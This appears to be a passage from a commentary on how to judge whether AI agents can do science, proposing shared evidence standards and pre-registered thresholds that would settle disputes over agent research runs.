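The commentary also suggests that a new concept would be more conclusive evidence than a correct calculation, if the concept, once explained, lets other people understand a subject and build on it. Its examples include natural selection and the ring structure of benzene. An AI that produced such a concept would certainly be doing science. But most scientists never produce one, so a critic who accepts nothing less is asking whether AI can do great science, which is a different question. The human teams help prevent this shift, because any standard that critics propose has to apply to them as well.

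Prominent people on both sides should therefore write down, before the first run, which results would change their minds. Collins would have to say which of the chosen fields are open, and anyone who blames failures on poor scaffolds would have to supply a better one by a fixed date. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar when they collected predictions from 12 collaborators, and they recommend that people with different expectations run such studies together. Members of their team read the same logs but disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, lacked judgement or become stuck on an early idea. If both sides agreed on a threshold beforehand, they could at least settle whether the agents had succeeded, even if they still disagreed about why.
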